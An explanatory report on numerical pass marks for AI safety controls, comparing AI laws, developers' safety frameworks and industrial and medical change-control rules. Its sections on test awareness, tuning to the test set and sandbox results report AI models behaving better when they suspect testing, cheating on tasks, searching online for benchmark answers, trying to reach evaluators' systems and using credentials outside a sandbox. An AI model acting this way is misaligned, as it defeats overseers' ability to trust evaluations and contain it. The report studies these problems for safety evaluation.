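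A fixed set of old attacks is still worth running, because a control that no longer stops them has got worse. The organisation can base the pass mark itself on the minimum effort needed to defeat the control. It might require that a team with stated skills, access and information fail to defeat it within 40 hours.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long its experts take to discover a "universal jailbreak", meaning a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards in general and not just for one request. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Every system they tested could still be bypassed in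 some way, so a pass-or-fail test would have recorded the same failure each time and missed the improvement.

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan. Its companion piece, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents an example safety case that connects the tests to a release decision. In the example, a hypothetical developer has experts estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, then uses a model to work out how much misuse that effort would deter.

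The second step matters because risk depends on how many people try to defeat a control and for how long, as well as on the effort required. If defeating the record control takes 40 hours on average, and 100 people each try for four hours, about ten of them should succeed, assuming that the chance of success is the same in every hour. Under the same assumption, one team's 40 hours without a success is weak evidence that the average is at least 40 hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 120 team-hours without a success. Since testers learn as they go, three teams working for 40 hours each would provide better evidence than 30 teams working for four hours each.

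IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, also defines four security levels, graded by the attacker each is meant to withstand.

| Security level | Attack it should withstand | Attacker's resources | Attacker's skills | Attacker's motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| 2 | Deliberate, by simple means | Low | General | Low |
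| 3 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

A plant's owner sets a target level for each zone and compares it with the level achieved. The levels don't include a measured time, and equipment qualifies mainly by having the security functions that the standard lists. The hospital couldn't accurately label its record control "level 2", because those functions were written for industrial equipment. It could borrow the standard's description of the attacker and add a number of hours, which would be more informative than either alone.

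Effort results depend heavily on whom the organisation hires. They also become outdated as attackers share methods and get better tools, so giving each one an expiry date would be sensible. Comparing companies is harder still. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. Comparability is the first of the four principles behind its recommendations.

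### Models that recognise tests

Some controls depend on a language model's behaviour, such as refusing requests or, for an AI agent, staying within its permissions. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, a pass may show only how it behaves in tests. A small classifier that only scores messages is much less likely to have this problem.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, reports results from tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives this figure. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, concludes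 that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting differently because of it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents using six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

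A small experiment on a newer model found a large effect in the more familiar direction, with the model behaving better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's.

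Using interpretability tools, Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct a measured failure rate for the effect without knowing its size and direction.

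Realistic tests are the most promising remedy. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classed 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Most of the tests were identifiable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and networks. To simulate those tools, a second model was given access to the original code and past tool responses. A detector shown one real and one simulated run picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. AISI has also built a tool that simulates realistic deployment settings.

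An organisation can also measure the effect directly by running the same cases with different statements about the purpose of the test. If the results differ, it should judge the control by the worst of them.

Neither remedy deals fully with rare, dangerous opportunities. These rarely occur in ordinary traffic, so testers have to stage them, and models recognise staged scenes. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the evaluation group Apollo Research saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

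A failure in a staged test still counts as evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. It is safer to let a failure block the release until someone has explained it, even though Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that some test failures exaggerate the problem in real use.

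### Tuning to the test set

When engineers fix only the misses they have seen, the test score improves while similar gaps remain. Nessler and colleagues require that no information about the test cases reach the training process, either through the data or through what the engineers know. They reject fixed test sets for certification because nobody could rule out that some cases had leaked. Instead, they want testers to draw the cases after training ends.

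Models can also look for a test's answers instead of solving its problems. Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers to the BrowseComp benchmark online. In another case, AISI accidentally set an impossible test, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. Answers should therefore be kept where the system under test can't reach them, and people should check how it achieved any suspiciously good score.

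The usual remedy is to keep two sets of cases. Engineers study the development set freely, while a separate team holds a sealed acceptance set. If that team reports only "pass" or "fail", the hospital can use the sealed set more than once. The engineers cannot learn from a "fail" which messages caused it, so each new version is still independent of the sealed cases. The hospital then divides its 5% risk among the attempts. For five attempts at 1% each, the sealed set needs 459 emergencies, and a version passes only if it misses none. This calculation no longer holds once anyone reveals the missed messages, or even the number of misses.

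After the last attempt, the sealed cases can join the development set and the hospital can collect new ones. At 2,000 emergencies a year, collecting 459 cases takes about 12 weeks, so a team that releases every month can't have a new set for each release.

Image recognition research suggests that fresh test sets can also mislead. Researchers had used the same ImageNet test images for years when Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new ones in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that years of tuning were probably not the main cause of the drop. A hospital that refreshes its test set should therefore also run the previously approved version of the control on the new cases, to see whether a change in results comes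 from the cases or the control.

### What a pass still covers

If the sample is random, recent and sealed, a pass supports the claim that the tested configuration probably misses fewer than 1% of emergencies of the same kinds and in the same mix as those sampled. For the record control, a pass means that no team of the stated skill defeated it in the hours allowed. For a model's own behaviour, a pass covers the situations and test descriptions that the evaluators tried.

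The hospital can calculate how many emergencies can fall outside the sampled domain before the control exceeds its limit of 20 misses a year. Suppose the control misses 0.5% of the emergencies inside the domain and, at worst, all of those outside it. It then stays within the limit only if no more than about ten of the year's 2,000 emergencies fall outside. If testing shows only that the miss rate inside the domain is below 1%, the limit leaves no room for emergencies outside it. Showing a rate below 0.5% takes 598 emergencies without a miss, twice as many as in the original plan, so it will often be cheaper to send unfamiliar kinds of message straight to a nurse.

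## Thresholds required by law and declared by organisations

The hospital had to choose its 1% limit itself, because the main AI laws don't set a maximum miss rate for any safety control. The strictest law requires organisations to set thresholds before testing a system. Others require only a written account of how the organisation handles risk. Developers of the most capable models mostly describe in words what their safeguards should achieve, and the few numbers they have published are hard to connect to any level of harm.

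### The EU AI Act

Article 9(8) of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to the practice described so far. For high-risk systems, it requires that "testing shall be carried out against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, must test the system this way before it goes on the market or into service.

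"Prior defined" rules out choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, and "probabilistic" allows for a control that sometimes fails. But the Act gives no value and no method for deriving one. A limit of 1% at 95% confidence would fit the wording, and so would 10%, if the provider could defend it as appropriate. Article 9 also requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, again without specifying a frequency. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found that the rules commonly set out the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give too little guidance on how to do one.

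These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. The listed uses include emergency patient triage, so either date could apply to the hospital's control, depending on whether regulators treat it as a medical device.

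### The EU Code of Practice

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and they can show they meet them by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Under Measure 4.1 of its safety chapter, a signatory defines tiers and acceptance criteria for each large-scale risk. The tiers must be measurable, but a signatory can define them by what a model can do, without estimating how likely harm is. Kyrychenko and colleagues summarise Measure 4.2 as requiring a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable to keep the model off the market, or restrict or recall it, then add mitigations and assess the risk again.

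The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for uncertainty in the assessment and in the mitigations. It has no rule for sizing that margin comparable to the one in the hospital's test plans, where the number of cases determines how far below 1% the measured miss rate has to be. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), hosted on the website of the evaluation group METR, closely follows the Code's structure. It applies margins "based on uncertainty levels" and allows a release only when the risk is "deemed acceptable", so two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

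### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic AI risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, adds that the framework must cover how the developer applies mitigations, reviews whether they are adequate before deployment, and uses outside evaluators.

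The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no numerical limit on how likely a catastrophe may be or how often a safeguard may fail. One of the definition's exclusions, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, is for information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. A developer could therefore leave requests for such information out of its count of misses, which would make its miss rate hard to compare with another company's.

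Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, but outsiders have few ways to check whether they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. It presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence, with companies designing their own risk management and disclosing the evidence behind it while public bodies check their claims. But a year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and they want the state to get better at evaluation. California's decision will probably matter elsewhere, since the law has already inspired similar ones in New York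 and Illinois. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on regulating advanced models through published safety frameworks.

| Rule | What the organisation must settle in advance | Miss rate set by the rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9(8) | Metrics and probabilistic thresholds for testing | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
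| EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers or other acceptance criteria, with a safety margin | None | Voluntary, in use |
| California's SB 53 | A published account of capability thresholds and mitigations | None | In force |

Of the three, only Article 9(8) clearly requires a number for testing. A developer can satisfy the other two with a well-documented process.

### Performance goals for medical devices

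Makers of AI medical devices in the United States have published numerical pass marks for years. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public decision summaries often give a performance goal and the result. In 2018, the FDA authorised a well-known device, IDx-DR, to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a doctor interpreting them. Its trial produced usable results for 819 patients.

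| Endpoint | Goal | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease whom the device detected | Above 85% | 198 with the disease | 87.4% |
| Specificity: share of patients without it whom the device cleared | Above 82.5% | 621 without it | 89.5% |

Both measured rates exceeded their goals. But with only 198 diseased patients, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to about 82%, so the trial did not show that the true figure is above 85%. A regulator that applied the hospital's rule, which compares the confidence bound with the limit, would have failed the device on sensitivity. To judge how strict a test was, a reader therefore needs to know both the goal and whether it applied to the measured rate or to the bound.

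In *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria*, Shrestha (2025) used a language model to extract performance goals and results from the FDA summaries of 784 AI devices, and warns that some errors may remain. The median goal was 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, while the median results were 89.6% for sensitivity and 92.5% for specificity. For devices that alert a clinician, the median goal for time to notification was 210 seconds and the median result was 47 seconds. Shrestha found 6,396 results but only 2,217 goals, so many results seem to have no published goal.

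An 80% goal would allow the hospital to miss 400 emergencies a year, causing 20 serious harms. That goal makes more sense for software that gives a radiologist a second opinion, because the radiologist examines every scan anyway.

The way makers set these goals transfers no better. Shrestha, a partner in a consultancy that promises a finished FDA submission in three months, recommends starting with a reasonable guess and then looking for evidence to justify it. Shrestha ranks the FDA's own requirements for that type of device as the best evidence, followed by the record of earlier devices and then expert opinion. If an earlier device reported only its result, the maker subtracts ten percentage points and rounds to the nearest five, so a competitor's 89.6% becomes a goal of 80%.

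This threshold is set by comparison and does not depend on how many patients a miss would harm. If each new device only just met a goal set ten points below the last one's result, performance would fall steadily. In practice, devices beat their sensitivity goals by a median of about 11 points, which roughly offsets the ten-point reduction. Shrestha also advises refining the guess as evidence accumulates, which does no harm during development as long as the maker stops refining it before the final test.

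### What AI developers have declared

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scores all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% or 50% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one it fully meets. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risk, and another scored those on governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency.

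Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from omitting practices that at least one competitor had already promised.

Numerical thresholds were among the weakest areas. On thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 10% and the other ten companies scored 0%. No company stated its tolerable risk as a severity combined with a probability. Scores were slightly better for security against model theft, where Google DeepMind received 50% for numerical thresholds because it ties capability levels to a published scale of security levels from RAND, a research institute.

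The next table compares four developers, using the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored.

| Developer | Harm it aims to prevent | What its safeguards against misuse must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Catastrophic harm, with risk kept below "acceptable levels" | Attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to obtain greatly increased help consistently |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Resistance to attacks, monitoring for harmful use, and access restricted to vetted users |
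| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | "Severe harm", which it doesn't define | A safety case for each model, with mitigations it "may include" |
| xAI (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | An answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries |

Some of these documents have since changed. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its policy, which removed its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May that relates its practices to SB 53 and the EU Code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how the company defines and manages the most serious risks.

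Revisions can also remove numbers. Version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework described one dangerous capability as substantially accelerating AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates".

The scores measure what companies promise in writing, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice could be better or worse. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. For safeguards, the gap between what companies measure and what they commit to is visible without any scoring. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed refusal and recall rates for their classifiers, but not the rates at which they would have refused to release.

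### The two limits in xAI's framework

xAI (2025) promised "quantitative thresholds" in the risk management framework it published in August. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of them. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered "less than 1 out of 20" restricted queries and had a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

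The first limit is an acceptance threshold in the sense used here, so xAI's score of 0% for numerical safeguard thresholds seems odd. Stelling and colleagues may have classed the limit as a measure of how dangerous the model is rather than how well its safeguards work, since they gave xAI 10% for numerical thresholds on how dangerous a model is.

Neither limit is demanding. If a system answered 5% of restricted queries and each attempt were independent, someone who asked 14 different questions would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would meet the dishonesty limit. The post calls both thresholds near-meaningless because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. That is fair for the second, but the first could have some value as a minimum requirement if xAI also stated how many queries it would use and how difficult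 they would be. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes at least 59 queries, even if the system answers none of them.

A limit also does little to constrain a company that doesn't report whether it complied. According to the post, xAI did not say whether it had met the limit on restricted queries. For Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, xAI argued that the MASK results did not "pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The deployment criterion had no exception for coding models. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card (a public report on a model's testing), despite its commitment to share evaluation results. They add that xAI dropped specific capability thresholds that were in a draft of the framework, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

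xAI has replaced the framework twice. xAI (2025) dated the first replacement 31 December, and xAI (2026) dated the latest 30 June. Both sort model behaviours into three groups: potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses. The limits of 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 belong to the August 2025 text, so anyone who wants to hold xAI to them should check the June 2026 version first.

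Reporting has improved since Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives response rates to harmful queries and reports that the model refuses almost all of them in chat, even under attack. Outside evaluators also tested an early version of the model. Unless someone compares that version with the one customers use, the evaluators' results apply only to the early version.

### A measured rate without a pass mark

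Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, show how much the assessment of a safety test depends on a declared limit. Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to restrict what an AI agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

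The fall from 39% is large enough to establish with a few dozen scenarios per model. Reliably detecting the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would take roughly 96,000 scenarios per model, so for practical purposes the two newer models did equally well.

Neither comparison makes 3.1% a pass, because Anthropic did not set, before the test, a rate at which it would hold the model back. Readers can't tell from 3.1% alone whether 5% or 10% would have stopped the release. Anthropic's overall judgement that the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour was low is based on several kinds of evidence. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because a weakened sandbox exaggerates the opportunity to misbehave, and the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested may distort the rate in either direction. A limit for this test would still have been useful as one condition among several.

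### Should developers commit to numbers?

Developers' main argument for relying on judgement is that the science is too young. Nobody yet knows how attack success rates translate into the chance of a catastrophe, so a number fixed today could be badly wrong, and a company that had promised to follow it would have to either make a bad decision or break its promise. OpenAI expects its approach to keep changing as capabilities, evaluations and legal requirements develop. Meta describes some subjectivity as unavoidable in its framework and wants to weigh a model's benefits as well as its risks. Stelling and colleagues accept part of this argument, allowing that low scores may be natural in a field without decades of practice.

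The other argument, made by the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals release models with weaker safeguards. Several frameworks explicitly allow for this. In the May 2025 version of its framework, for example, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

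Critics object to that flexibility because a promise to act "as appropriate" can't be broken, so regulators and customers have nothing to check. Stelling and colleagues found such wording in commitments about the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. They also warn that standards tied to competitors' behaviour could weaken across the whole industry.

The developers are right that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are too uncertain to support a precise limit. Their argument is much weaker for the performance of a safeguard. A company that already measures its classifier's miss rate, or the hours experts need to defeat it, can state in advance what result would block a release. If the limit turns out to be badly chosen, the company can change it before the next test and publish its reasons, as Anthropic did when it revised its policy.

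The law currently gives developers a reason not to commit to measurable thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises a miss rate below 2% takes on a legal risk that a company promising "robust safeguards" largely avoids. California could remove this advantage of vague promises by requiring every framework to name the measure, the limit and the test for each main safeguard, while letting the developer choose the values. The state's inspectors could then check whether the developer had met its stated limits.

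Such a rule would have to cover the numerical threshold, the test, and the consequences of failing it. Of the four frameworks compared here, xAI's had the clearest numerical limit on a safeguard, but it scored 5% for its treatment of risk, the lowest of the twelve companies.

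## How industrial and medical rules decide that a change needs new testing

Passing a test protects patients only while the system stays unchanged. Rules for industrial and medical equipment therefore require the owner or maker of a safety control to examine each change before putting it into use. The rules differ on which changes need a full new test and when the maker must return to a regulator.

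### Failures that began with a change

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) studied 34 incidents involving control systems and identified the primary cause of each. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the cause was an inadequate specification in 44% of cases and a change after commissioning in 20%. Design and implementation accounted for 15%, operation and maintenance for another 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

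These figures are only a rough guide. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the incident analysis of the 1995 edition unchanged, and a fifth of the 34 incidents is only about seven. HSE also wrote the booklet to raise awareness, so the cases may not be typical. Testing after a change also does not address the largest category. If the hospital's definition of an emergency left out overdoses, every new version could pass the test and still miss them.

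FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports an analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998. Software failures accounted for 242 of them, and in 192 of those (79%), the maker had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release.

The recall figures don't show that an update is riskier than a first release, because a product has one first release and may have many updates. First releases led to 50 recalls. If the average product had five updates, each round of updates led to about 38. But a maker that tested only its first releases would still have missed the source of four in five software recalls.

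MD+DI's *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic* cites a consultancy's more recent finding that recalls related to software change control rose by 214% between 2010 and 2015. That figure is harder to interpret than earlier ones because, without the counts, it could mean a rise from 10 recalls to 31 or from 100 to 314.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is a well-known case of software that became dangerous in a new setting. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL reused software routines from earlier machines. One of those machines, the Therac-20, also had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25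 and relied more on software.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to two deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the whole system in which software runs, so reusing well-tried software doesn't make a new system safe.

A rule that required new testing only after a code edit would not have required it in this case. The hospital could make the same mistake without changing its classifier. If it dropped the nurse's evening review that had justified a 2% limit, the limit would return to 1%, and a classifier that passed at 2% might fail.

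AECL's safety analysis from March 1983 apparently left out software errors. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, with no justification. After the second overdose, AECL blamed a faulty microswitch, changed it and told users the machine was now safer. Four of the six overdoses came after that. A repair is therefore a change that needs testing, and the test has to show that the repair prevents the original failure.

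### The procedure in IEC 61508

IEC (1997) set out a procedure for modifications in a draft of the first part of IEC 61508, and the 2010 edition follows the same sequence:

1. An authorised person issues a request that describes the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect.
2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis, which has to cover safety while the work is going on as well as afterwards, and any other changes under way at the same time.
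3. The responsible person authorises or refuses the change on the strength of that analysis.
4. If the change affects functional safety, the engineers return to the appropriate phase of the safety lifecycle (the sequence from hazard analysis through design and testing to operation) and carry out every later phase again.
5. They log the request, the analysis, the new test results and all the documents affected.

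How much work engineers repeat depends on which phase they return to. If a boiler's owner replaces the program that reads the pressure sensor, the engineers can probably start again at software design. If the owner wants to run the boiler at a higher pressure, the engineers have to start at the hazard analysis, because the shutdown may now need a higher SIL. IEC also warns that the tests used at installation may not be valid or practicable on running equipment.

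A new law can prompt a request even when no engineer wants to alter the control. So can a change in how people use the equipment, or a higher rate of demands than the designers predicted. If the hospital's emergencies doubled, the highest acceptable miss rate would halve to 0.5%, and the control would need a new test although nobody had changed it.

Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues write in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* that IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis but gives no guidance on how to do one. They see some merit in the lack of guidance, because developers and assessors can agree on what each case needs, but they say it leaves newcomers "totally in the dark". They have seen inadequate analyses delay products by months or years.

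Their own method starts with traceability records, which link each requirement to the code, tests and earlier analyses that depend on it. The team uses these to list everything the change affects, assesses the risks of making the change and of not making it, and only then chooses the tests. This requires people who know the code, the tests, the users and the field of application. *So what's an impact analysis*, by the certification firm exida, adds some practical questions, such as which released versions have the problem and whether the change touches any safety-critical modules. For a simple change, the answers can go in the ordinary change record.

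Suppose a hospital wants to add a line to the assistant's system prompt asking for shorter replies. The classifier reads only the patients' messages, so the new line can't change the score it gives a particular message. But shorter replies may include fewer follow-up questions, and a patient who first wrote "I feel a bit off" may never mention chest pain. The analysis should therefore record a possible effect on how clearly patients describe emergencies. A test that only replayed old messages through the classifier could not detect that effect.

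Engineers can't analyse a change they don't know about. The 61508 Association (2023) says assessors expect a software configuration management system to control items including safety requirements, source code, test plans and results, existing software that the developer builds in, and every tool they use to create or test the software. The system should also prevent unauthorised modifications. For the hospital, this means nobody should be able to edit the prompt or the routing rules on the live service without leaving a record.

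### Full tests and like-for-like replacement

Process plants call this procedure management of change. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires an analysis, before work begins, of how a software modification would affect process safety. The later steps resemble those of IEC 61508. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* explains that if the modification could affect safety, the plant returns to the first lifecycle phase that the change affects. A competent person who did not write the analysis reviews it. The standard also includes a functional safety assessment after modification, the last in a series of five that begins with the original hazard analysis.

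The first edition requires a full proof test after any change to the application logic, the program that decides when to act. A plant may make an exception if it reviews the change and tests part of the system to confirm that the engineers made the change correctly. This is a good rule for AI controls, because anyone who wants to do less than the full test has to justify it.

Replacing a part like for like is exempt from management of change. A plant can swap a worn relay for a new one of the same type without an impact analysis, though it still has to check that the new relay works. American process safety law has a similar exemption for a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification.

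The exemption for like-for-like replacements works for relays because their specification covers nearly everything that matters, such as voltage, contact rating and switching time. It works badly for language models because a supplier may sell a newer model with the same product name, the same interface and better scores on public tests, but none of these specifies how the model will respond to a patient who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. The hospital could reasonably apply the exemption when it replaces a failed server with one that has the same hardware and runs the same weights, settings and serving software, but it shouldn't apply the exemption to new weights.

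### Medical device software

Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer may change a controlled item only in response to an approved change request. The manufacturer must identify which activities the change requires it to repeat, including the choice of safety class, and verify the result. It must also consider whether the change could introduce new causes of a hazardous situation.

The remaining requirements depend on the software's safety class. For classes B and C, where an error could injure someone, the maker must also check whether the change could interfere with existing risk controls. When it reassembles the software, it must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change broke anything that used to work. Class A software is exempt from both duties. But since the 2015 amendment, makers of software in every class have had to test the complete system, and to test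 again if they change the software during system testing.

The standard classifies software as "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) if the maker did not develop it for the device or if its development records are inadequate. A supplier's language model would almost certainly qualify. The maker must record the exact version of each SOUP item and have a procedure for evaluating upgrades and patches. The maker can't do either if the supplier can replace the model without notice.

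The FDA takes a similar position on purchased software. The device maker remains responsible for showing that the software suits its use. After any change, however small, the maker has to re-establish that the software is valid. It analyses the effect on the whole system, then runs enough regression tests to show that the change has not harmed vulnerable parts that were not edited. Newer FDA guidance replaces only Section 6 of the 2002 document, which covers software for production and quality systems, so these principles still apply.

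### When a software change needs a new FDA submission

Testing a change and asking a regulator to approve it are separate duties. Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes lists a series of questions that help makers decide whether a changed device needs a new submission.

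The first questions identify changes that usually don't. One such change is made solely to strengthen cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. Another solely returns the device to the specification of the version that the FDA most recently cleared. The remaining questions identify changes that usually do need a submission:

- The change creates or alters a risk that could lead to significant harm and that the cleared device does not effectively control.
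- The change adds or alters a risk control for a situation that could lead to significant harm.
- The change could significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly associated with the intended use.

The general rules for devices also require a new submission for a major change to the intended use. If the answer to every question is no, the maker records its reasoning and releases the change after its own testing. The maker should compare the altered device with the last cleared version, not just the previous release, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one that nobody examined.

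Suppose the hospital's control were a medical device under these rules, and its maker moved the operating point from 0.3 to 0.5 to reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, this doubles missed emergencies from 20 to 40 a year and expected harms from one to two. The maker would edit only one number in a settings file, but the change would very likely require a new submission because it affects clinical performance and an existing serious risk.

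The exemption is harder to apply to a retrained classifier. The maker might retrain it to catch the phrase "bad indigestion" and argue that this only restores the device to its specification. With ordinary software, an engineer can often correct a single faulty line and show that the rest is unchanged. Retraining alters many weights, so the new classifier may start to miss another phrase. The change should therefore not count as "solely" restoring the specification, and should not be exempt, unless tests show that performance elsewhere has not worsened.

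### Plans that the FDA approves in advance

If every retraining needed a new FDA submission, device makers would have a reason to leave known faults in place. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid this. The maker describes future changes and the tests they must pass in its original submission, and the FDA reviews the plan with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

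The FDA approved an early plan of this kind in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that uses AI to guide people taking ultrasound images of the heart. Congress gave the agency explicit authority over such plans in December 2022. In its final guidance for AI-enabled devices, published in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | What the hospital's control might have |
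|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify | Retraining the classifier every quarter on newly labelled messages |
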